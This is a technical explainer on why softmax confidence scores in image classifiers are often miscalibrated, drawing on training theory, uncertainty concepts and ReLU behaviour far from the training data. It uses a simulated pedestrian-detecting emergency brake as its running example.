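# Softmax confidence in image classifiers and its limits as safety evidence

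## What a softmax score is and what calibration would require

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and most of these end with a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number, and engineers call that number the confidence. The softmax does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95 times in 100, though anyone who reads "pedestrian, 0.95" on a screen will take it to mean that. Whether they are depends on the network and the pictures.

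The difference matters when a machine acts on the answer. In a car with an automatic emergency brake, for example, radar might detect an object ahead, and a classifier might label the camera's picture of it as a pedestrian, animal or traffic cone. If the label is "pedestrian" and a collision is close, the car brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, SMIRK, whose camera network has to recognise pedestrians among the objects that the car would hit within four seconds. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its network is more complex than the three-class classifier because it is an object detector, which locates objects in a whole frame as well as naming them.

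Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. Or it may brake for a "ghost", an animal or a cone that the network has labelled as a person. They judged that this can also kill, and that the driver has no chance to counteract it. So the designer cannot make the car safe by having the classifier answer "pedestrian" whenever there is doubt, and a measure of that doubt would be very useful. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car-parts maker Bosch list unreliable confidence among nine safety concerns about neural networks in driving. They note that a car with a reliable score could give more weight to another sensor, hand control to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre.

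### From pixels to logits

A convolutional network takes in a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides many small blocks of weights, often three by three, across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies a block's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each block's sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, commonly a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero. Without this step, the whole stack would amount to one linear operation. Later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so their patterns cover more of the picture and can combine edges into something like a leg or a wheel.

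The layers before the last reduce the picture to a list of numbers, called its features. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant to give the class's logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and has no unit. During training, an optimisation routine adjusts the weights in all the layers to lower a loss over many labelled pictures. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the labelled class.

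### What the softmax keeps and what it throws away

For logits z₁ to z_K, one for each of K classes, the softmax value of class k is

exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax exponentiates each logit to get a positive number, then divides by the sum of these numbers so that the scores add up to one. The order of the classes doesn't change. Suppose a picture produces the logits 5 for pedestrian, 2 for animal and 0 for traffic cone. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and their sum is 156.8, so the scores are 0.9465, 0.0471 and 0.0064. The confidence is the highest score, about 0.95.

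Two changes to the logits show how much, and how little, that figure contains.

| Logits (pedestrian, animal, cone) | Sum of exponentials | Pedestrian | Animal | Cone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 2, 0 | 156.8 | 0.9465 | 0.0471 | 0.0064 |
| 0, −3, −5 (5 subtracted from each) | 1.06 | 0.9465 | 0.0471 | 0.0064 |
| 10, 4, 0 (each doubled) | 22,082 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | below 0.0001 |

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the scores, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The ratio between two scores therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. For example, the pedestrian score is e³, or about 20, times the animal score because their logits differ by 3. Infinitely many sets of logits produce the same scores, so nobody can work back from the scores to the logits. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on recalibrating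 groups of networks, makes this point in passing.

On one interpretation, that cancellation loses something of value. Evidential deep learning is a family of methods that treat a network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier fits this scheme if one takes the exponentiated logit as the evidence. The sum of exponentials is then the total evidence. It is 156.8 in the first row of the table and about 1 in the second, yet the scores agree to the last digit because the softmax divides the total out.

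We can't safely infer that the total measures how familiar the picture is. A loss that depends only on the softmax scores, such as cross-entropy, takes the same value whatever the total, so training does not push the total towards any particular meaning. Even if the total did hold information about how well the training pictures covered this one, the confidence would not reflect it.

Doubling the logits leaves the decision unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.9465 to 0.9975, which lowers the implied chance of error from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 400. Halving them would lower the confidence to 0.77. Rescaling the logits can therefore produce almost any stated risk for the same picture and the same ranking of classes. (Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibration, divides all logits by a single well-chosen number.) Sensoy and colleagues (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to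 Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, attribute the inflated score of the winning class to the exponential. This is only half right. The exponential turns modest differences between logits into large ratios, but training sets the size of the logits, and a network with smaller logits would have modest scores under the same exponential.

Softmax scores are also limited because they must add up to one. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, animal and cone, and the object on the road is a mattress. The output has no "none of these" option, so the three scores still add up to one, and the pedestrian score can be high if the mattress resembles a person slightly more than it resembles an animal or a cone. A score of 0.95 for "pedestrian" is therefore relative to the scores for "animal" and "cone".

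*Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes getting round the constraint by adding a constant term to the denominator, as though there were one more output with a fixed logit. The total then affects the scores again. With an extra logit of 0, "pedestrian" would score 0.94 in the first row of the table and only 0.49 in the second. Only testing the trained network can show whether a mattress in fact produces a smaller total than a pedestrian. An engineer could also add a fourth class, "other", and supply training pictures for it, but a finite set of pictures cannot cover every object that might fall off a lorry.

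### Calibration

Calibration is the property that would justify the natural reading of the score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, then 80% of its answers are right on the pictures where its confidence is 0.8, for example. A classifier is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower. The probability in the definition is taken over a distribution of pictures and labels, so calibration is a property of a network together with a population of pictures. The same network may be calibrated on pictures of dry summer roads but not on pictures taken in sleet.

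A single answer cannot be calibrated unless its score is exactly 0 or 1 and matches the outcome. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that one answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong.

The definition also covers only the winning class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compare it with a stronger condition that covers the whole output vector. Among all pictures that receive a given vector of scores, each class must occur at the rate given by its score. They use the weaker, top-class condition because it is more practical. This difference can be dangerous for an emergency brake. Suppose 100 pictures all receive the scores 0.65 for cone, 0.30 for animal and 0.05 for pedestrian, and the objects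 are 65 cones, 5 animals and 30 pedestrians. Top-class calibration is perfect, because the answer "cone" has a confidence of 0.65 and is right 65 times. But there are 30 pedestrians, six times as many as a score of 0.05 implies.

That matters because a sensible brake would not consider only the winning class. Suppose the designers count missing a pedestrian as nine times as bad as braking unnecessarily. Braking is then the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. When the stated probability is 0.05, the car drives on, although a pedestrian is there in 30 of 100 such cases. Lane notes that full calibration can matter in safety-critical uses because the right action may depend on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. He also describes an intermediate condition, class-wise calibration, which requires each class's score to be right when taken by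 itself. A brake that acts only on the pedestrian score needs class-wise calibration of that score, which a good result for top-class confidence does not establish.

Nobody can check the formula directly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set will hardly ever contain two pictures with exactly the same score, let alone enough to estimate a frequency. Researchers usually group predictions into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier would follow the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may involve very few pictures.

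Two summary numbers come from the same bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (number of predictions in bin / total number) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case may matter more than the average.

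Suppose we test the brake's classifier on 100 pictures. On 50 of them the confidence is 0.95 and 40 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 50 the confidence is 0.65 and 32 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.64 and a gap of 0.01. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.08, and the maximum calibration error is 0.15. Nearly all of the miscalibration is in the high-confidence group, where a designer would be most inclined to let the car act without a second opinion. With a confidence of 0.95, we would expect two or three errors in that group of 50, but there were ten.

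The absolute value in the formula keeps overconfidence and underconfidence from canceling out. If 40 of the answers at 0.65 had been right, average confidence and overall accuracy would both have been 0.80, so comparing them would have revealed no problem, but the ECE would have been 0.15. One defect of ECE is that the estimate depends on how one draws the bins, and Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics in the literature.

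### Four things that "certainty" can mean

People who ask whether a classifier is "certain" may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Calibration concerns how often answers with a given confidence are right across a population. The requirements for SMIRK also concern populations; for instance, the network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Such a figure can be correct and still mislead about a particular case. Suppose 100 answers have confidence 0.8, half of them given by day and half at dusk. If all 50 daytime answers and 30 of the dusk answers are right, the overall accuracy of 80% matches the score, but the score overstates the accuracy at dusk by 0.2. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares this with a medical test, where a patient wants to know how reliable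 the result is in her particular case and an average over all patients does not tell her.

At dusk, a small, distant upright shape that fills only a handful of pixels may be a child or a cone, and the picture may not contain enough information to decide. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the coin toss as the standard example, since even a perfect model of a fair coin can only give heads a probability of one half. More pictures of the same sort would not help, but a different sensor might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when described by one feature can separate cleanly once a second feature is added, and a heat-sensitive camera could provide that second feature for the child and the cone. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only relative to a given set-up.

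**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from a lack of knowledge, here what the model's training has left open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question. A single probability distribution has trouble distinguishing the two cases. Its probabilities must sum to one, so an even split has to represent both known randomness and ignorance.

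For that reason they conclude that a standard softmax network captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, because it gives probabilities without any information about how far to trust them. Even saying that it captures aleatoric uncertainty overstates it, since the score only estimates the ambiguity and can be badly wrong on a kind of picture that the training set hardly contained. An evenly split score would at least look like a warning, but the formula doesn't guarantee one for such a picture. A mattress can produce the logits 5, 2 and 0 just as a pedestrian can.

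More training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, though textbooks often define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a constructed case. A hidden coin toss fixes the label in one region of inputs, and all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated to the toss. However much of this data one collects, uncertainty about a label in the unvisited region stays at its maximum, but a single observation from that region removes it completely. The case is deliberately extreme, since daytime pictures do carry some information about night. The preprint also gives a milder version, in which a small share of the training data comes from the missing region and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. For a car maker, this means that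 another million pictures from the usual roads may do very little to reduce uncertainty about situations that rarely occur there.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities, and argues that two concepts cannot cover everything people use them to describe. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the words once distinguished two notions of probability, the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. They are still useful labels for the ambiguity of an image (aleatoric) and the gaps in what a model has learned (epistemic), as long as nobody treats them as two quantities that can be read off a softmax score.

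A softmax score can be used just to rank answers from safer to riskier, but good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. In Lane's example, a classifier gives ten pictures a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on those ten, but its score doesn't help find the three mistakes. A score can also rank answers usefully while being grossly overconfident. With two classes, doubling every logit pushes the confidence scores towards one but leaves the pictures in the same order. (With three or more classes, the order can change.) Hayta and colleagues use softmax scores for ranking on recordings of spoken commands, where the classifier withholds its answer if the uncertainty passes a threshold. They report results comparable to those of the more elaborate evidential method. This finding is about ranking on speech, and it doesn't show that answers scored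 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

An engineer who relies only on the order of the scores does not need the calculation that set the brake's threshold at 0.1. She would instead test thresholds on labelled pictures until the brake missed no more than the permitted 7% of pedestrians. That threshold would not need to mean anything as a probability, but it would depend on the pictures she used to tune it. If fog lowered pedestrians' scores, the brake would miss more of them at the same threshold.

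## Theory of training: how the usual loss produces inflated scores

There is a good argument for trusting softmax scores, and it rests on the loss. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Suppose that among all pictures of a certain kind of upright smudge at dusk, 70% show a pedestrian and 30% a cone. If a two-class network gives "pedestrian" the score p on these pictures, its average loss is

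−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

with natural logarithms. This comes to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.95, and the minimum is 0.61, at p = 0.7. Exaggeration doesn't pay, because at p = 0.95 every cone costs −log 0.05, or about 3. The same reasoning applies to every kind of picture and to any number of classes. So if a network were flexible enough to give each kind of picture its own scores, and engineers trained it to the minimum of the loss on unlimited data, it would output the true conditional probabilities. It would then be calibrated in the strongest sense, for the whole vector of scores.

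The argument fails for real training sets because they are finite. Hardly any two photographs are identical, so a given picture usually occurs once, with one label. If that label is "pedestrian", its observed frequency for the picture is 100%, and the loss is lowest when the "pedestrian" score is 1. A large network has enough weights to fit each training picture more or less individually. The flexibility that the argument requires then does harm, because the network can give this smudge a score far from those of very similar smudges labelled "cone".

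### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, the loss on an image depends only on its margin m, the logit of the labelled class minus the logit of the other. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). As m rises, the loss falls more and more slowly but never stops falling, so no finite margin minimizes it.

Misclassified training pictures limit how far scaling up the logits can lower the loss. Their margins are negative, and scaling up all the logits makes them more negative. Once the scale is large enough, this raises the loss on those pictures by more than it lowers the loss on the correctly classified ones. At 100% training accuracy this limit disappears, because scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every training picture.

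In a simple case, the margin has the same size m on every picture, and the right class scores highest on all training pictures but on only 90% of test pictures.

| Margin m | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 90% |

Raising m from 2 to 4 cuts the training loss to a seventh and increases the test loss by more than a quarter, while the test errors stay the same. Confidence goes from slightly too low to much too high. The test loss is lowest at m = log 9, about 2.2, where the confidence is 0.90 and matches the accuracy. If the network had also been wrong on 10% of its training pictures, training would have settled at that margin and the scores would have been calibrated. The scale is too large because the optimiser sets it on pictures that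 the network always gets right, where a confidence of 1 is correct.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this growth never ends for linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes its logits as weighted sums of the inputs, as the last layer of a network does with the features. The proof assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning some linear classifier gets every example right. It also assumes that training puts no penalty on large weights and uses plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

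Under these conditions, the training loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and the weights grow as log t without limit. The growth is logarithmic because the slope of the loss at a large margin m is about e^(−m), so each step adds an amount of that order to the margin. Every further unit of margin therefore takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights settles on the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Soudry and colleagues proved the same for softmax and cross-entropy with several classes, for almost every separable data set.

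Confidence on any new picture therefore tends to 1, unless the picture lies exactly on the boundary, and the calibration error tends to the error rate. Nobody trains for long enough to reach that limit, since going from a margin of 2 to a margin of 4 takes about seven times as many steps, but training still moves confidence towards it. The second theorem of practical interest is that if the limiting boundary gets even one validation picture wrong, the validation loss eventually rises during training at least as fast as log t.

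Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Epoch | Size of weights (norm) | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
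| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network makes fewer mistakes at the end than at epoch 50, yet its validation loss has more than doubled. If the wrong answers account for nearly all of that final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

Their advice is to ignore the rising validation loss and use the error rate to decide when to stop training. This is sensible when only the label matters. It is poor advice for the emergency brake unless someone recalibrates the scores afterwards, because the brake should act whenever the pedestrian score exceeds 0.1. Longer training makes the network slightly better at naming objects, but when it misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian score is more likely to be far below any plausible threshold.

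### From linear classifiers to networks

Most networks are not linear, and *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) goes well beyond the linear case by studying homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Convolutional networks with ReLUs are homogeneous if their layers have no biases (added constants), and the power is then the number of layers, L.

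Lyu and Li start from a point in training when the loss is low enough that every training image must be classified correctly. From then on, the size of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L). The output depends on the L-th power of that size, so the logits grow roughly as log t, as in the linear case. They also studied the normalised margin, which is the smallest training margin with the size of the weights divided out. A smoothed version of this margin never decreases, so training keeps improving the boundary between the classes while it inflates the logits.

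The two effects have opposite consequences for safety. A larger normalised margin tends to mean that it takes a larger change to a picture to flip the answer, and Lyu and Li observed this improvement on both training and test pictures. A larger scale only raises the scores. When Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the scale grew enough to bring the training loss below 10^(−800) after 9,000 epochs. The network then gave the labelled digit in every training picture a score within 10^(−800) of 1, which is closer to certainty than any amount of evidence about a handwritten digit could justify.

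### Overconfidence without memorisation

Lane gives memorisation as the usual explanation for overconfidence, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that it is not the only one. A small model trained on plenty of data may therefore still be overconfident, even though it can no longer fit every training example.

Logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier, is overconfident even in about the most favourable setting possible. In this setting, the labels come from a logistic model, so the classifier has the right form, and the expected loss has its minimum at the true weights. There are also far more examples (n) than inputs per example (d). Yet when the fitted model gives its predicted class a probability p, for any p between 0.5 and 1, that class is correct less often than p. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n,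 so doubling the number of examples would about halve it, but the model would still be overconfident.

The cause is noise in the estimated weights. When the fitted model gives a group of inputs the same logit, part of that logit reflects the true weights and part reflects accidents of the training sample. The true logits of these inputs therefore scatter around a value closer to zero than the fitted logit, which is a form of regression to the mean. This shift alone lowers the true frequency below the model's score. The scatter lowers it further because the logistic curve flattens towards 1, so an input with a logit above the average gains less probability than one equally far below it loses.

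The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, that nothing penalises large weights, and that the number of inputs d and the number of examples n both go to infinity in a fixed ratio, with d/n small. The fixed ratio matters because in the classical analysis, where d stays fixed while n grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence is a systematic bias when d is not negligible compared with n, which is usually the case with images.

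Simulations with 100 inputs per example and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the predicted curves almost exactly. Bai and colleagues then fitted a linear softmax classifier to the raw pixels of five CIFAR-10 classes, using 25,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each. The classifier was overconfident, even though pixels are not Gaussian and a linear model is wrong for photographs. To rule out the wrong model as the cause, they drew new labels at random from the fitted model, so that a linear softmax model was correct by construction. When they trained again on these labels, the overconfidence got worse.

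Bai and colleagues also found that overconfidence depends on the shape of the function that turns a logit into a probability. For a specially constructed function that bends upwards just above zero, the classifier is underconfident, but only for scores between about 0.50 and 0.51. Overconfidence is therefore not mathematically inevitable, but a penalty on large weights is a more practical way to reduce it. They note that such a penalty generally reduces calibration error as long as it shrinks the weights without turning them too far from the true direction, and that the best penalty for calibration may differ from the best one for accuracy.

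### Rare classes

Pedestrians are rarer than cars in most road footage, and children are rarer than adults. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyze how such class imbalance affects the logits of a linear classifier when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. They study separable data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one per class.

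On test examples, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, and the tail that crosses the decision boundary consists of errors. On training examples, the logits follow the same curve with the tail cut off, because every logit that would have fallen short of the margin sits exactly at the margin. This is overfitting, since the classifier makes the errors in the tail on the test set but not on the training set.

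The cut is not the same for both classes. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15%, more than half of the minority's training logits were at the margin, a far larger share than for the majority. Training logits therefore overstate performance much more for the minority class than for the majority. The same pattern appeared with real photographs, in a linear classifier trained on 512 features from a pretrained convolutional network. The features came from 555 CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and deer, a tenth of them deer.

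The theory explains why accuracy drops most for the rare class, and its authors recommend building the class sizes into the loss so that the rare class gets a larger margin. For the brake, the main concern is the pedestrian score. If pedestrians are the rare class, the optimiser sets the scale of the logits on a training set where the model misses no pedestrians, but on new images the misses come disproportionately from that class. A top-class calibration figure could easily hide this because it also averages over all the cars and cones.

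### Labels that hide disagreement

The labels can also inflate scores. Image data sets usually record one class per picture as a "one-hot" label, with 1 for that class and 0 for all the others. Where people disagree, the label commonly goes to the majority. If seven in ten annotators see a pedestrian in a blurred shape at dusk and the majority decides, every such picture enters the training set as a pedestrian. The loss on these pictures is then lowest at a pedestrian score of 1. Unlike the earlier failures, this one persists even with unlimited data.

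Peterson, Battleday and colleagues make this argument formally in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Majority labels are the best training targets only if the true probability of every other class is zero. Drawing each label at random in proportion to the annotators' votes would again put the minimum of the loss at the voting shares. The harm therefore comes from always choosing the majority class, not from using one-hot labels.

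To measure how much people disagree about what a picture shows, researchers collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 per picture, and published them as CIFAR-10H. They trained eight convolutional architectures on these pictures twice, once with the usual labels and once with the share of votes each label received, then tested them on the 50,000 pictures that normally serve as the training set. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. On photographs of related but different things, such as zebras in place of horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. In cross-validation, the networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

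The theory of margins predicts that last result. A target of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and any larger margin raises the loss, so the margin stops growing on the ambiguous pictures. On pictures where all 51 judges agree, the target is still exactly 1, so training continues to push the logits apart.

Voting shares may not be the right probabilities, though. Peterson and colleagues treat human judgement as the gold standard because there is no other way to estimate how likely each class is given a blurred thumbnail. But the share of people who see a cat in a blur need not equal the share of such blurs that are cats. A road system may have a better source of labels, because the car gets closer and a later frame often shows what the object was. Labels from later frames are samples of the true class, and they don't have the majority problem.

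### Curvature and calibration

More recent work looks for the origin of miscalibration in the geometry of the loss as a function of the weights. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) claim in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that calibration error follows sharpness throughout training because both depend on the average of e^(−m) over the examples, where m is now the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit.

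They prove that the ECE is at most (K − 1) times this average, where K is the number of classes. If the network classifies every example correctly, the ECE is also at least 1/K times the average. Sharpness has a similar upper bound, provided that the logits don't change too quickly as the weights change.

In the two-class example with m = 4, the average over the training pictures is e^(−4), about 0.018, so the training ECE must lie between 0.009 and 0.018, and it does. On the test pictures, the 10% with a margin of −4 contribute e^4 each, which raises the bound on the ECE to about 5.5. The actual value is 0.08. Since an ECE cannot exceed 1, the theorem puts no limit on the calibration error for new pictures, which are the ones that matter.

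The experiments show the same division. Morosini and colleagues trained a small network without convolutions on CIFAR-10 using five optimisation methods and correlated ECE with sharpness over the course of training. On training data, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. On test data, they were at least 0.96 for three methods, including ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. AdamW is a serious exception because it is one of the most widely used optimisers. Muon produced very large margins and an almost perfect ECE on training data, but severe overconfidence on test images. Two quantities that rise and fall within the same run will also correlate even if neither causes the other, and Morosini and colleagues themselves attribute the correlation to a common cause.

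Morosini and colleagues also tried a remedy, a loss with two extra terms. One penalises predictions that change under small alterations to the picture designed to cause errors, and the other penalises margins that vary steeply with the pixels. With a 20-layer convolutional network, the test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 for Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 for stochastic gradient descent. For SAM, a method designed to find flat regions of the loss landscape, it fell only from 0.020 to 0.017, which is within the spread between runs. Accuracy did not fall. These were short runs that reached test accuracies of 75% to 85%, against about 91% for Soudry and colleagues' network, and Morosini and colleagues say they don't claim that the bounds are tight or that their assumptions hold for all deep networks.

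### How far the proofs reach

None of these theorems covers a deep convolutional network as engineers normally train one. Lyu and Li's proof comes closest, but for ReLU networks it requires infinitely small training steps and no biases, and it applies only to training images. To infer overconfidence on new images from growing training margins, one has to assume that the logits of new images grow in step and that some answers stay wrong. Both assumptions are plausible, and the CIFAR-10 run above matches what would follow from them, but the full argument is a conjecture for deep networks. Engineers also commonly penalise large weights or stop training early, which ends the growth at a finite scale that the theorems do not predict.

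The d/n law of Bai and colleagues has no proven counterpart for deep networks either. If d is the number of weights, modern networks often fall outside the theorem because they have more weights than training pictures. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) exactly analysed an intermediate case, networks with a first layer of fixed random weights and a trained last layer. They derived the joint distribution of true and stated probabilities and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The calibration error of the best-regularised classifier did not simply rise or fall as the network got larger. Averaging over many plausible settings of the last layer gave well-calibrated scores but more errors. The derivation replaces the features with Gaussian variables that have the same averages and correlations.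 Mathematicians have proved that this replacement is valid for random features, but its validity for learned features is still a conjecture.

The evidence on size from real networks is mixed too. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident even when they were more accurate, which fits the memorisation account. But Lane cites Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's structure matters more than its size, and that recent networks without convolutions are among the best calibrated. Size and the shape of the loss together evidently don't determine how well calibrated a network is.

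The theorems fit one common practice much better. A company with few images will often take a pretrained network, freeze everything but the last layer, and retrain that layer on its own data. The features are then fixed and the trainable part is linear. With several hundred features and about as many images, the data will often be separable. If it is, and the engineers use plain gradient descent with no weight penalty, the result of Soudry and colleagues applies exactly. The classifier's scores then depend on how long it was trained as well as on what is in the image.

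## Theory of unfamiliar inputs: high scores far from the training data

The theory of training deals mostly with pictures that resemble the training set. A car will also meet objects that nobody photographed for it, and we would like its classifier to spread the scores for these evenly over the classes. ReLU networks, which are very common, can instead give nearly the whole score to one class. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a large enough factor brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes. Apart from one mild condition, this holds regardless of the weights or how engineers trained them.

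### Why the confidence tends to 1

For a given image, each ReLU in the network is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). As long as this pattern stays the same, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is an affine function of the pixels (a weighted sum plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. There are finitely many patterns, and therefore finitely many regions. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual pooling layers.

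A straight line from the origin (an all-black picture) through a picture x and onwards consists of the points αx, where α is the factor that multiplies every pixel. The line can't leave a region and come back, because the region is convex and would also contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k along the line is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the region's weights for the class and a_k is a constant. Each logit is therefore linear in α, with slope v_k · x. The class with the largest slope eventually has the highest logit, and the gap between its logit and every other class's grows linearly with α. A gap of m makes its softmax score e^m times the other class's, so its score tends to 1 as α grows.

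Suppose the slopes for pedestrian, animal and cone are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the constants are 0, 1 and 2.

| Factor α | Pedestrian logit | Animal logit | Cone logit | Pedestrian score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 25 | 16 | 7 | 0.9999 |

An input can score highly as a pedestrian without looking anything like one. Training set the slopes of the class scores to separate the training images, and those slopes stay the same in regions that had no training images.

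The mild condition is that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region. If pedestrian and animal shared the steepest slope, the gap between their logits would stay constant and neither score would approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition except in a region where every ReLU of some layer is off, which makes the output constant. Even then, the theorem would fail only for that region. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes with different weights tie for the steepest slope.

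Temperature scaling cannot remove the effect, because dividing the logits by a fixed number makes the slopes shallower but leaves them unequal. With a temperature of 2, the pedestrian score in the example reaches 0.950 at α = 35 instead of α = 20, and it still tends to 1. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold also fails, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1. Adding an ordinary "other" class doesn't guarantee a fix either, because its slope, like that of any other class, will be the steepest in only some directions.

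The softmax alone is not to blame. A radial basis function (RBF) network can use the same softmax, but it computes each logit as a sum of bumps centred on the N training pictures x₁ to x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where c_kl is the weight of bump l for class k and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every training picture, all the bumps are close to zero. So are all the logits, and each of the K classes scores about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let C be the largest difference between two classes' weights, added up over all the bumps. Every score is then within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training picture is at least

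(1/γ) log(C / log(1 + Kε)).

With three classes, γ = 1 and C = 10, a distance of 2.4 brings all scores within 0.01 of one third. Raising C to 1,000 increases that distance only to 3.2. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

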